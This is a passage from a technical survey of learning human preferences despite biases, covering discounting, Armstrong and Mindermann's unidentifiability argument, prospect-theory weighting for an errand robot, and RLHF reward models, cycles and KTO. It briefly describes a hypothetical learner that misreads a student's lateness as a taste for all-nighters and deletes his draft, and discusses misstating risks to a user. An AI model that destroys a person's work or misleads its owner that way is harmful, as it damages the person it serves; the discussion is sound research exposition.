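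Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state, with both Q-values calculated using her own discount and her own way of planning. The same holds for a sophisticated agent, with the Q-values calculated her way.

Consistent agents leave this ambiguity too, but in their case it is harmless as long as the assistant uses the same discount as the agent. If we add z to tomorrow's benefit and subtract d(1)z from tonight's reward, where d(1) is the weight the woman gives to tomorrow, the two changes cancel for her and her behaviour stays the same. But for an assistant with discount γ, the value of working changes by (γ − d(1))z. Unless γ = d(1), we can make that value as high or as low as we like by choosing z.

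Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to almost every episodic task, meaning one that always ends within a fixed number of steps, because it only requires that the agent's choices affect her chance of reaching at least one state before the end. If d(1)/d(0) ≠ γ, then for every reward R₁ there is another reward R₂ that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under γ. This holds whether the person is resolute, naive or sophisticated. Another theorem covers discounts that agree on the first step and then diverge. For example, hyperbolic weights with k = 1 begin 1, 1/2, 1/3, while exponential weights with γ = 0.5 begin 1, 1/2, 1/4. For such discounts, this theorem guarantees a problem only in some environment, which need not be typical.

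These results show that a misleading reward exists, but they don't show that a learner would choose it. A learner with sensible prior beliefs might give little weight to a reward under which finishing a report has no benefit. The theorems also have less to do with human inconsistency than the gym example suggests. The condition holds if a person discounts at 0.9 and the assistant at 0.99, even though both are consistent. Engineers could easily create such a mismatch by accident. Economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, but in reinforcement learning, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it is often a setting for the user to tune, partly because discounting keeps the totals finite.

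A little more knowledge can also remove the ambiguity. If the woman could turn down tomorrow's benefit for a known reward of 0, the learner could infer the benefit's size from how often she accepted it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a more general result that the learner can identify the reward exactly if it knows some way of behaving that earns 0 on average in every state.

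Watching her commit in advance would also help. Suppose she can book a work session a day ahead, and the learner knows that booking is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself and doesn't change what the work is like. When she decides whether to book, the session is worth 0.33, −0.5 and 1.17 to her under the three rewards, so she would usually book it under the first and third but not the second.

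### Separating values from biases

So far, the learner has known what kinds of bias to look for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner without this knowledge. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. The learner sees only her policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always output π. So even complete knowledge of her behaviour does not rule out any reward.

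Any set of data fits countless theories, and the usual response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. If the woman watches television every evening, these explanations all fit:

- She wants nothing. Her reward is always 0, and her planner outputs π whatever the reward.
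- She wants to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes earns 1 and any other earns 0, and her planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to do anything but what she does, and her planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

All three explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour can generate π, because applying the planner to the reward takes only a short instruction, so no such pair can be much shorter than π. A programmer who has π can construct each of the three by adding a few lines.

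A more reasonable account is that she wants the report finished and gives too much weight to the present. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that such accounts are longer because they have to specify each bias in detail, including how strong it is in every situation. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, citing Slovic and Tversky's experiment on Allais's questions. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might still favour a reasonable account.

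Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the planner p and reward R fit her behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative. Reversing both signs takes hardly any extra code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a woman who wants the report finished from one who wants it unfinished and is systematically bad at getting what she wants.

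A machine that guesses the wrong reward can incur a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and others, which implies that whatever policy the machine follows, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence.

Yet people judge each other's wishes and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have derived these beliefs, which the paper calls normative assumptions, from observation alone. Asking the woman what she wants doesn't avoid the need for such assumptions, because her answer is more behaviour, and the learner has to assume that it reflects her reward. Their argument doesn't show that good assumptions are rare or controversial. Hardly anyone would object,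 for example, to assuming that people are not trying to make their own lives as bad as possible.

### Learning the bias from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few such assumptions help. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and others were short-sighted or misjudged probabilities. Each kind had a version with noise and one without.

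A neural network played the part of the planner, and Shah and colleagues assumed that each person planned in the same way in every grid. This doesn't rule out the reversed reward, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one method, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the behaviour. The table gives the reward that an optimal planner earned by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

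| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisily rational | Bias learned, some rewards known | Bias learned, starting from optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |

Learning the bias helped most when the learner knew some rewards and the person was both inconsistent and noisy. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal behaviour and gave the learner no rewards, the score fell to 2.6%. But the network and reward it learned better predicted what people would do in new grids. For naive discounters without noise, accuracy rose from 62% to 71%. The learner predicted behaviour better while learning almost nothing useful about what the person wanted, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem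 in practice.

The neural network also introduced errors. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour, the score for inconsistent people without noise was about 96%, higher than with either way of learning the bias. In these grids, then, a mistake about discounting lowered the score less than an imprecise planner did. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a person eventually reaches the best square, the learner can identify it without understanding the route. This wouldn't help with the woman and her report, because she usually doesn't reach the good outcome. For inconsistent people with noise, the exact planner scored only 48%.

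Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner and train a network to infer the reward directly from behaviour, using examples in which the reward is known. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person. It also worked for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, even though the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal and never showed the object being picked up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

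The method doesn't require anyone to know what people's biases are, but it does require people to behave in later use as they did in the training examples. It also needs thousands of rewards that are already known. A programmer can set the reward of a simulated procrastinator, but not that of a real person. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that an experimenter who collects pairs of behaviour and reward has to get the rewards from people somehow, and any wrong assumption about their biases at that stage will end up in the data. The method therefore still depends on normative assumptions, which are now in the reward labels.

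### When a known bias helps

In simulations where the learner knew the person's bias, Chan and colleagues found that biased behaviour often revealed more about the person's reward than perfectly rational behaviour, which they had expected to reveal the most. For example, Alice's doughnut shows that she values lunch at the café between 8.2 and 20. If she were consistent and didn't discount, she would walk straight to the café for any value above 2, so her path would show only that the value was above 2. Noise can also help. The woman who watches television on 73% of evenings reveals how far apart she values her two options, whereas always picking the better one would reveal only their order. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while noisy behaviour identifies it completely.

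They also simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner did barely better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed. After watching them, the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of about a half, up from about a quarter.

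This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Chan and colleagues' learner was given the bias and only a short list of possible rewards. When it wrongly modelled a biased person as merely noisy, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior.

Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often good enough. Suppose the learner watching the woman with the report knows that the effort has a disutility of 6 but takes k to be 0.5 rather than 1. It will infer a benefit of 7.5 instead of 10, but still conclude that finishing the report is worthwhile. However, Schwarzer and colleagues cite a result by Hong and others showing that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, even a tiny error in the behavioural model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

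Assuming the wrong bias is riskier. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late after several sleepless nights because he underestimated the work. A learner that attributed the late finish to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he could do it again.

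A learner can also mistake inexperience for preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as someone trying different kinds of film. It assumes that her average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. A learner that copies her latest choice will then do nearly as well as she does, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values each option. The assumption also excludes a persistent procrastinator, whose average loss never shrinks.

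People's preferences also depend on what they believe about the machine. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study how people compare two examples of a machine's behaviour, such as a car taking a short road along a cliff and a car taking a longer, safer road. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while someone with the same goals who expects mistakes may prefer the safer one. In an experiment, the researchers changed people's beliefs about a machine's abilities and found that their preferences changed too. A learner that assumes people expect perfect driving could therefore wrongly conclude that someone who chose the safer road dislikes the cliff road, rather than doubts the car's ability.

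## A robot that learns from people who overweight rare accidents

Someone who avoids the cliff road may overestimate the car's chance of crashing. Or she may know the true chance and still overweight it, as people do in cumulative prospect theory. A learner that assumes she maximizes expected utility can't represent this overweighting, so it infers from her caution that she minds a crash more than she does.

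### From probabilities to decision weights

The theory uses a weighting function w, which turns a probability p into the weight that a person gives it. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived this one from axioms about choices between gambles:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), with γ between 0 and 1.

When γ is 1, w(p) equals p. As γ falls, the curve gets flatter in the middle and steeper at the ends. For any γ below 1, probabilities below 1/e, or about 0.37, get too much weight and those above it get too little. Prelec notes that this makes people keener on lottery tickets and more averse to rare accidents. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.08 and a 50% chance about 0.45. *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* reports experiments that support the general shape, with the curve starting to bend the other way at about 0.40.

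When a gamble has several outcomes, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give the example of a die that pays the player the number shown if it is even and costs her that number if it is odd. She can lose $5, $3 or $1, each with probability 1/6. The weight on each loss is w of the probability of doing at least that badly, minus w of the probability of doing worse. With Prelec's function and γ = 0.61, the weights are

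- losing $5: w(1/6) = 0.24;
- losing $3: w(1/3) − w(1/6) = 0.35 − 0.24 = 0.11;
- losing $1: w(1/2) − w(1/3) = 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10.

The $5 loss gets more than twice the weight of the $3 loss, though they are equally likely. Gains are weighted the same way, starting from the largest. The gamble's value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its decision weight.

Weighting each outcome separately would give absurd results when there are many outcomes. Suppose a robot simulates an action 50 times, and every run ends in a slightly different loss. Each run has a probability of 2%, and w(0.02) is 0.10, so the weights would add up to 5. Cumulative weights add up to 1, and the worst run gets 0.10 and the next worst 0.03.

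### One collision, four penalties

Suppose the errand robot can take the mail through a crowded lobby, where it may bump into somebody, or go the long way round. A collision is as bad for its owner as a delay of 100 seconds. If the risk of a collision is p, she will accept a delay of up to 100 × w(p) seconds to avoid it. A learner that assumes expected utility divides that delay by p to get the penalty for a collision:

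| Collision risk | Decision weight | Longest delay she accepts | Penalty the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.039 | 3.9 seconds | 3,900 |
| 1% | 0.079 | 7.9 seconds | 790 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 14 seconds | 280 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 45 seconds | 90 |

For simplicity, the example leaves out the theory's value function, so every second of delay is equally bad.

A learner trained only on choices at a 1% risk infers a penalty almost eight times too large. At a 50% risk, it would expect her to accept a delay of 395 seconds, when she would accept only 45. A learner trained at a 50% risk infers a penalty of 90 and underestimates how long she would wait to avoid a 1% risk, predicting less than a second. No single penalty fits both choices, and a larger state doesn't help, because this is the same violation of independence as in Allais's questions.

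A learner whose behavioural model includes the weighting function can do better, provided that it sees her choose at more than one level of risk. The delays she accepts at 50% and 1% are in a ratio of about 5.7, whereas expected utility requires a ratio of 50. With Prelec's function, only γ = 0.61 gives 5.7, and the penalty must then be 100. The choice of function matters too, but much less. Tversky and Kahneman used

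w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

for losses. A learner that fitted this to the same two delays would infer a penalty of about 115.

An eightfold error is probably too high for a typical person. The figure of 0.61 is Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains, using their own formula rather than Prelec's. For losses they estimated 0.69, which in their formula gives a 1% risk a weight of 0.04, a fourfold error. Their estimates came from 25 graduate students, and they described the fit as reasonably good only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to losing $3 for certain, which is 1.5 times the average loss, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14, which is 3.5 times the average.

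Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. If the owner ignored a 1% risk, she wouldn't accept any delay to avoid it, and the learner would infer that she doesn't mind collisions.

### A test with simulated users

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of learner in a simulation. A robot moved among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces, choosing from seven actions, such as stopping or turning left. They simulated each action 50 times in each scene and recorded five features: the robot's distance from the nearest pedestrian, how far it made pedestrians deviate, its progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features, with weights such as 0.30 on progress and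 −0.25 on collisions.

Simulated users then compared pairs of actions, with the same kind of noise as in Boltzmann rationality. One user followed expected utility. Two followed cumulative prospect theory, one with the 1992 parameters and the other with stronger distortions. The first learner assumed expected utility, and the second estimated the reward and the prospect theory parameters together.

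Tung and colleagues tested each learner in new scenes and measured its regret, which is the value lost when the learned model picks a different action from the user's. For all three users, the learner with the matching model had lower regret. When the user followed expected utility, the second learner's extra parameters only made it less efficient. When the user followed prospect theory, the second learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the first learner's stayed higher.

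No human subjects took part, and the matching learner wins partly because the simulated users follow the formula it fits. Real people may fit neither model, as McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments on Allais's problems suggest. The simulation is also weak evidence about very rare accidents. With 50 runs per action, the smallest estimated risk above zero is 2%, and a true risk of 1% would produce no collisions about 60% of the time. Finally, low regret shows that the learner picks the actions the user would pick, but not that it has found her true penalty for a collision.

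### Earlier experiments with people

Researchers had already tested related models on human drivers. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended a method that Anirudha Majumdar and others had presented earlier that year using a simpler driving game. Ten participants in a realistic simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car ahead carried on, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. Participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. Singh and colleagues fitted their model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another.

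Their model has no weighting function. It assumes that a driver considers a set Q of probability distributions and judges an uncertain cost Z by the worst of them:

ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], over all q in Q.

If Q contains only the true distribution, the driver minimizes the expected cost. The most cautious driver stayed about six car lengths back, and the model estimated that this driver put the chance of braking between 0.5 and 0.85. It predicted the distance between the cars with 22% less error than a model that assumed the driver minimized expected cost. The two models estimated similar costs for this driver, so the improvement came from modeling the driver's attitude to risk rather than from different costs. For a driver who stayed about three car lengths back, the improvement was only 2.6%.

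However, braking three times in ten is not rare, and participants had to learn the probabilities by watching. The cautious driver may simply have overestimated how often the other car braked. At about the same time, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) developed another method in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* and tried it on a model of how ride-sharing passengers respond to price changes.

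In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) used cumulative prospect theory to predict what a robot's human partner would do. They first asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Stopping meant a fine for returning the car late, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most people chose to stop whether the chance of the light turning red was 95% or 5%, although accelerating was better on average at 5%. With γ = 0.61, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.14, so the ticket's expected cost of $25 counts as about $71. Prospect theory predicted people's choices much better than the noisily rational model at 5%, but there was no significant difference at 95%.

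In the second experiment, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower, and ten people in the laboratory built it in 75% of trials. When the robot in the laboratory used a model that assumed people would maximize their average score, it often reached for the cup they wanted. When it used the prospect-theory model instead, its arm travelled less and the tower took less time to build, though each person did only one recorded trial with each model.

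The cup stacking is weak evidence that people overweight small probabilities. With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory overweights probabilities below 0.37, including the 20% chance of winning 105 points. It therefore predicts that people will build the unstable tower, which it values at about 16, compared with 14 for the alternative. Kwon and colleagues' model succeeded because it estimated its parameters from people's choices. The noisily rational model can't predict that more than half of people will choose the option with the lower average, whereas prospect theory has enough free parameters to match almost any split between two options.

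### Copying the weights or correcting them

Kwon and colleagues' robot needs the distorted weights because it has to predict its partner. A robot that acts for its owner could keep her penalty for a collision but use the true probabilities. Suppose it has correctly inferred a penalty of 100 seconds and a γ of 0.61, and the long way round takes 5 seconds more than a lobby with a 1% risk of collision. With her weights, the risk counts as 7.9 seconds and the robot goes the long way, but with the true probability it counts as 1 second and the robot crosses the lobby. Copying her weights can also make the robot less cautious. If the risk is 50% and the detour takes 48 seconds, the risk counts as 45 seconds with her weights, so the robot crosses the lobby, but as 50 with the true probability, so it takes the detour.

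Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two roles for such a machine. As a proxy agent, it represents its user and should replicate her attitude to risk. As an off-the-shelf tool, it exists to achieve good outcomes, so its developers should set its attitude to risk or tightly limit it. In their example, two diners, Nate and Kate, agree that restaurant A is more than twice as good as restaurant B and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A. Nate tries A, while Kate prefers B because she is certain to get a table. An assistant that maximized expected value would send Kate to A, even though it knew how much she liked each restaurant and had the odds right.

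The robot could copy the owner's extra weight on rare accidents because that weight may be part of what she wants. Any weighting function other than w(p) = p violates independence, and many people kept choices that violate it after thinking them over. She may also trust a robot more if it takes the risks she would take. *Humanline* (2025) applies this approach to language models by building people's perceived probabilities into the training. The owner's caution might also reflect doubts about the robot's estimate of 1%, and those doubts could be justified.

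The case for correcting her is strongest if she overweights small risks because she finds probabilities hard to work with, since she would then probably want the robot to do the calculation for her. Oprea's experiments suggest that people overweight small risks for this reason, but Bernheim and colleagues dispute this. Clatterbuck and colleagues focus instead on people who care more about the worst outcomes, partly because it is hard to tell whether someone's treatment of small probabilities is an attitude to risk or an error in reasoning.

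The robot also needs to know which of her choices to correct. Under expected utility, her choices at 1% and 50% imply penalties of 790 and 90. The robot arrived at 100 by assuming that prospect theory correctly separates her values from her probability weights. The philosopher Johanna Thoma raises a similar problem about people's inconsistent attitudes to small and large gambles. According to the abstract of her Global Priorities Institute talk, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, expected utility theory rules out the inconsistency but doesn't determine which attitudes need adjusting.

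The answer also depends on whether the robot considers one trip or many. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, connects this to what she calls the moral proxy problem, the question of whom a machine acts for. A designer can frame each decision as one person would face it, or consider the combined effects of all such machines' decisions. Over 10,000 trips, a 5-second detour adds up to 50,000 seconds. Crossing the lobby would cause about 100 collisions, which at 100 seconds each are as bad for the owner as 10,000 seconds of delay. If the owner applies her distorted weights to each trip separately, she chooses the detour every time. But the number of collisions over all the trips would almost certainly be between 60 and 140, so she would choose the lobby even if she applied the same weights to the total.

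The people in the lobby might object to a hundred collisions, whatever the owner prefers. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have duties to society as well as to users, which may justify limits on the risks a user's machine can take. Such limits could matter most when accidents are likely, because a robot that copies an owner who underweights likely accidents would be reckless with other people.

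Another option is to change the probabilities that people see. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) proposes applying the inverse of the weighting function to a model's stated probabilities, so that people perceive them correctly. With Prelec's function and a γ of 0.61, the robot would have to tell its owner that a 1% risk is about 1 in 200,000, which would be deceptive. It could instead show her the totals for 10,000 trips, which are 14 hours of delay for the detour and about 100 collisions for the lobby. If she then chose the lobby and agreed that her earlier choices were wrong, the robot would have a good reason to use the true probabilities. If she still wanted the detour, it would have more reason to copy her weights, or to reconsider whether she really considers a collision only as bad as a 100-second delay.

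## Training language models on human comparisons

The errand robot's owner revealed her attitude to risk by choosing between risky options. People who give feedback on language models hardly ever make such choices. An annotator typically reads a prompt and two finished responses, then picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many of these comparisons and trains the language model to write responses that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

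### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = 1/(1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive this choice model by assuming that the annotator adds an independent random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each response's reward and picks the response with the higher total. With two options, this is Boltzmann rationality with a noise constant of 1.

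The log odds of a choice therefore equal the difference in reward. If annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's reward is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher. If they also prefer B to C 75% of the time, A's reward is 2.20 above C's, and the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 90% of the time. A neural network computes r, and the developer adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

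The language model then learns to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses the model writes, so it grows as the model drifts from the copy. The constant β, again unrelated to present bias, sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model. It treats β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward and fits the language model directly to the comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry formula.

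The formula builds in completeness, because every response gets a number and any two numbers can be compared. It also builds in transitivity, and even a particular strength of preference. If people prefer response A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 90% of the time.

### What annotators never choose between

Comparisons can test transitivity if annotators judge three responses to one prompt in every pairing, and they can test framing effects if the developer varies the wording of the instructions. But choosing between two finished texts involves no probabilities, so it can't test the independence axiom. It also involves no delay. The annotator judges once, and the reward model gives the whole response a single score, so the data can't show whether judgements change over weeks.

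The training objective nevertheless averages rewards over all the responses the model might write, which assumes independence. Suppose annotators prefer a brilliant answer to a bland one 73% of the time, and the bland one to a harmful one 99.3% of the time. The reward differences are then about 1 and 5. Ignoring the penalty for drifting from the original model, a model that always gives the bland answer scores the same as one that gives the brilliant answer five times in six and the harmful one otherwise. Annotators were never asked to choose between these two models, and many would probably reject the second.

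Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that choosing between two language models means choosing between lotteries over responses. They prove that no training method that sees only which response is better can always find the most preferred model. Correcting dangerous medical advice on one prompt and polishing the style on another each count as one win, so the data don't show which improvement to give up when the model can't have both. Their proof assumes that preferences over models satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it too relies on independence, which they don't test.

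In principle, the Bradley–Terry formula recovers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each response. But nearly everyone would choose a correct sentence over one with an obvious spelling mistake, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so both improvements would look equally important. Most datasets also compare each pair only once. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone.

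Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because the test used the same kind of data as the training. The payments were also hypothetical, and the prices people put on bets often contradict their choices between them. Unlike the choices, the amounts contain information about how strong a preference is, but they may have their own biases.

### Three consistent annotators and a cycle

Even if every annotator is perfectly consistent, their pooled choices may not be. Suppose three people rank three responses:

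- Ann: A ≻ B ≻ C
- Ben: B ≻ C ≻ A
- Cal: C ≻ A ≻ B

Ann and Cal prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cal prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, though no individual's do. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a reward model cannot exactly fit the same two-thirds majorities. Odds of 2 to 1 require A's reward to exceed B's by ln 2, B's to exceed C's by ln 2, and C's to exceed A's by ln 2. These three differences add up to about 2.08, but for any three rewards, A minus B, B minus C and C minus A must add up to zero. The formula's best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split in each comparison.

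A more detailed reward model can make this worse. Before scoring a response, the network converts it into a list of numbers, and responses with the same list get the same reward. Dong and colleagues prove that the shortfall in fit has two parts, one from treating different responses as the same and one from inconsistent comparisons among the responses the network distinguishes. More detail shrinks the first part but can enlarge the second by exposing more cycles. In their experiments, which included rankings of jokes and sushi, the total shortfall was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

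Dong and colleagues also cite a result by Liu and others that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That can't hold for every group, because if 90% of annotators share one ranking, the majority follows it on every pair, however many annotators there are.

A single person who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A violates transitivity, as some participants in the Bonn experiment did to avoid regret, and no reward over the responses fits her choices. Ann, Ben and Cal, by contrast, could each have a reward of their own, and the developer's problem is how to weigh their wishes. Pooled data don't distinguish the two cases, because a single person who follows the cycle two times in three would produce the same percentages. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the types of annotator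 in a mixed group, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

Intransitive comparisons probably come more often from disagreement between people than from intransitivity in one person's choices. In Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's experiment, even people whose prices contradicted their choices mostly chose transitively.

### Dropping the single reward

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and others introduced in 2024, avoids assigning a score to each response. It uses a preference model that predicts how often one response beats another, and treats training as a game between two language models. The aim is a model π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

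max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the average probability that a response from π beats one from π′. For Ann, Ben and Cal, the solution is to write A, B and C a third of the time each, which wins half the comparisons against any opponent. A model that always wrote A would lose two times in three to one that always wrote C.

Nash learning removes the assumption that preferences are transitive, but it can handle risk worse than a reward model does. The model that writes a brilliant answer five times in six and a harmful one otherwise wins 61% of comparisons against a model that always writes the bland answer, because a harmful answer counts as only one loss. The reward model rated the two as equal, but Nash learning would favour the dangerous one.

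The preference model needs to represent cycles. The General Preference Model (2025) gives each response a vector instead of a number. In two dimensions, we can picture responses as points on a circle, where each one beats those up to half a turn ahead of it. Three points evenly spaced around the circle then form a cycle, but no fourth point can beat all three, because the three never fit into the same half of the circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that extra dimensions allow a response that beats the whole cycle in some cases, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle that no response can beat. This is a serious defect if annotators disagree about three mediocre responses and all prefer a fourth.

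Huang and colleagues therefore add the two kinds of score together:

s(y₁, y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂) + c(y₁, y₂),

where r is an ordinary reward and c is the vector model's cyclic term. A response with a high enough r beats everything in the cycle. With the small model Gemma-2B-it, this improved the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%. The gain was clearest on questions with ties, which are not cycles, so it is weak evidence that cycles were the problem. Language models trained with the combined score also reached a win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares their responses with another model's. They did better than models trained with either component alone, but Huang and colleagues had also changed the training algorithm, so the cyclic term can't take all the credit.

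### Prospect theory as a training objective

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took a different part of human choice as their starting point. Kahneman–Tversky optimization, or KTO, needs only a label for each response, desirable or undesirable, like a thumbs up or down. It works as follows:

1. Measure how much more likely the response has become during training: r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This plays the part that money plays in prospect theory.
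2. Subtract a reference point z₀, the KL divergence between the model and its frozen copy.
3. Convert the difference into a value with the S-shaped logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A desirable response is worth λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)), and an undesirable one is worth λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)).
4. Adjust the model to raise the average value.

With β = 0.5 and λ_D = 1, raising r for a desirable response from z₀ to z₀ + 3 increases its value from 0.50 to 0.82. Raising r by another 3 increases the value only to 0.95. As in prospect theory, each further gain adds less value. If the model makes desirable responses more likely by diverging indiscriminately from its copy, z₀ also rises, and the value hardly changes.

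KTO leaves out or replaces other parts of prospect theory. It uses a logistic function because the power function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 made training numerically unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues also left out probability weighting, arguing that people don't see the full range of what a language model might write. The weights λ_D and λ_U take the place of loss aversion, but both are 1 by default, so losses count no more than gains.

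The reference point is an average over everything the model could have written, not something the annotator held or expected. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify it by assuming that people judge a response against all those possibilities. Calculating the average would be too slow, so they estimate it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same small batch. The reference point for a question about tax may therefore depend on which other questions are in the batch. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) describes the reference point as a constant that only controls where the loss flattens out, and reports replacing it after training became unstable.

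The results were strong all the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, on the same feedback with several objectives, and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K) and a set of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

| Objective | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
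| KTO with a straight line instead of the S-curve | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| KTO, undesirable responses counted double | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| KTO, desirable responses counted double | 43.0% | 45.3% |

The S-curve and the reference point both help, but counting undesirable responses double, which is close to how heavily people weigh losses of money relative to gains, cut the score on the reasoning tasks by 22 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable responses between one and one and a half times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest that producing good answers matters more on most benchmarks than avoiding bad ones, and that tasks such as preventing toxic output may need the reverse weighting.

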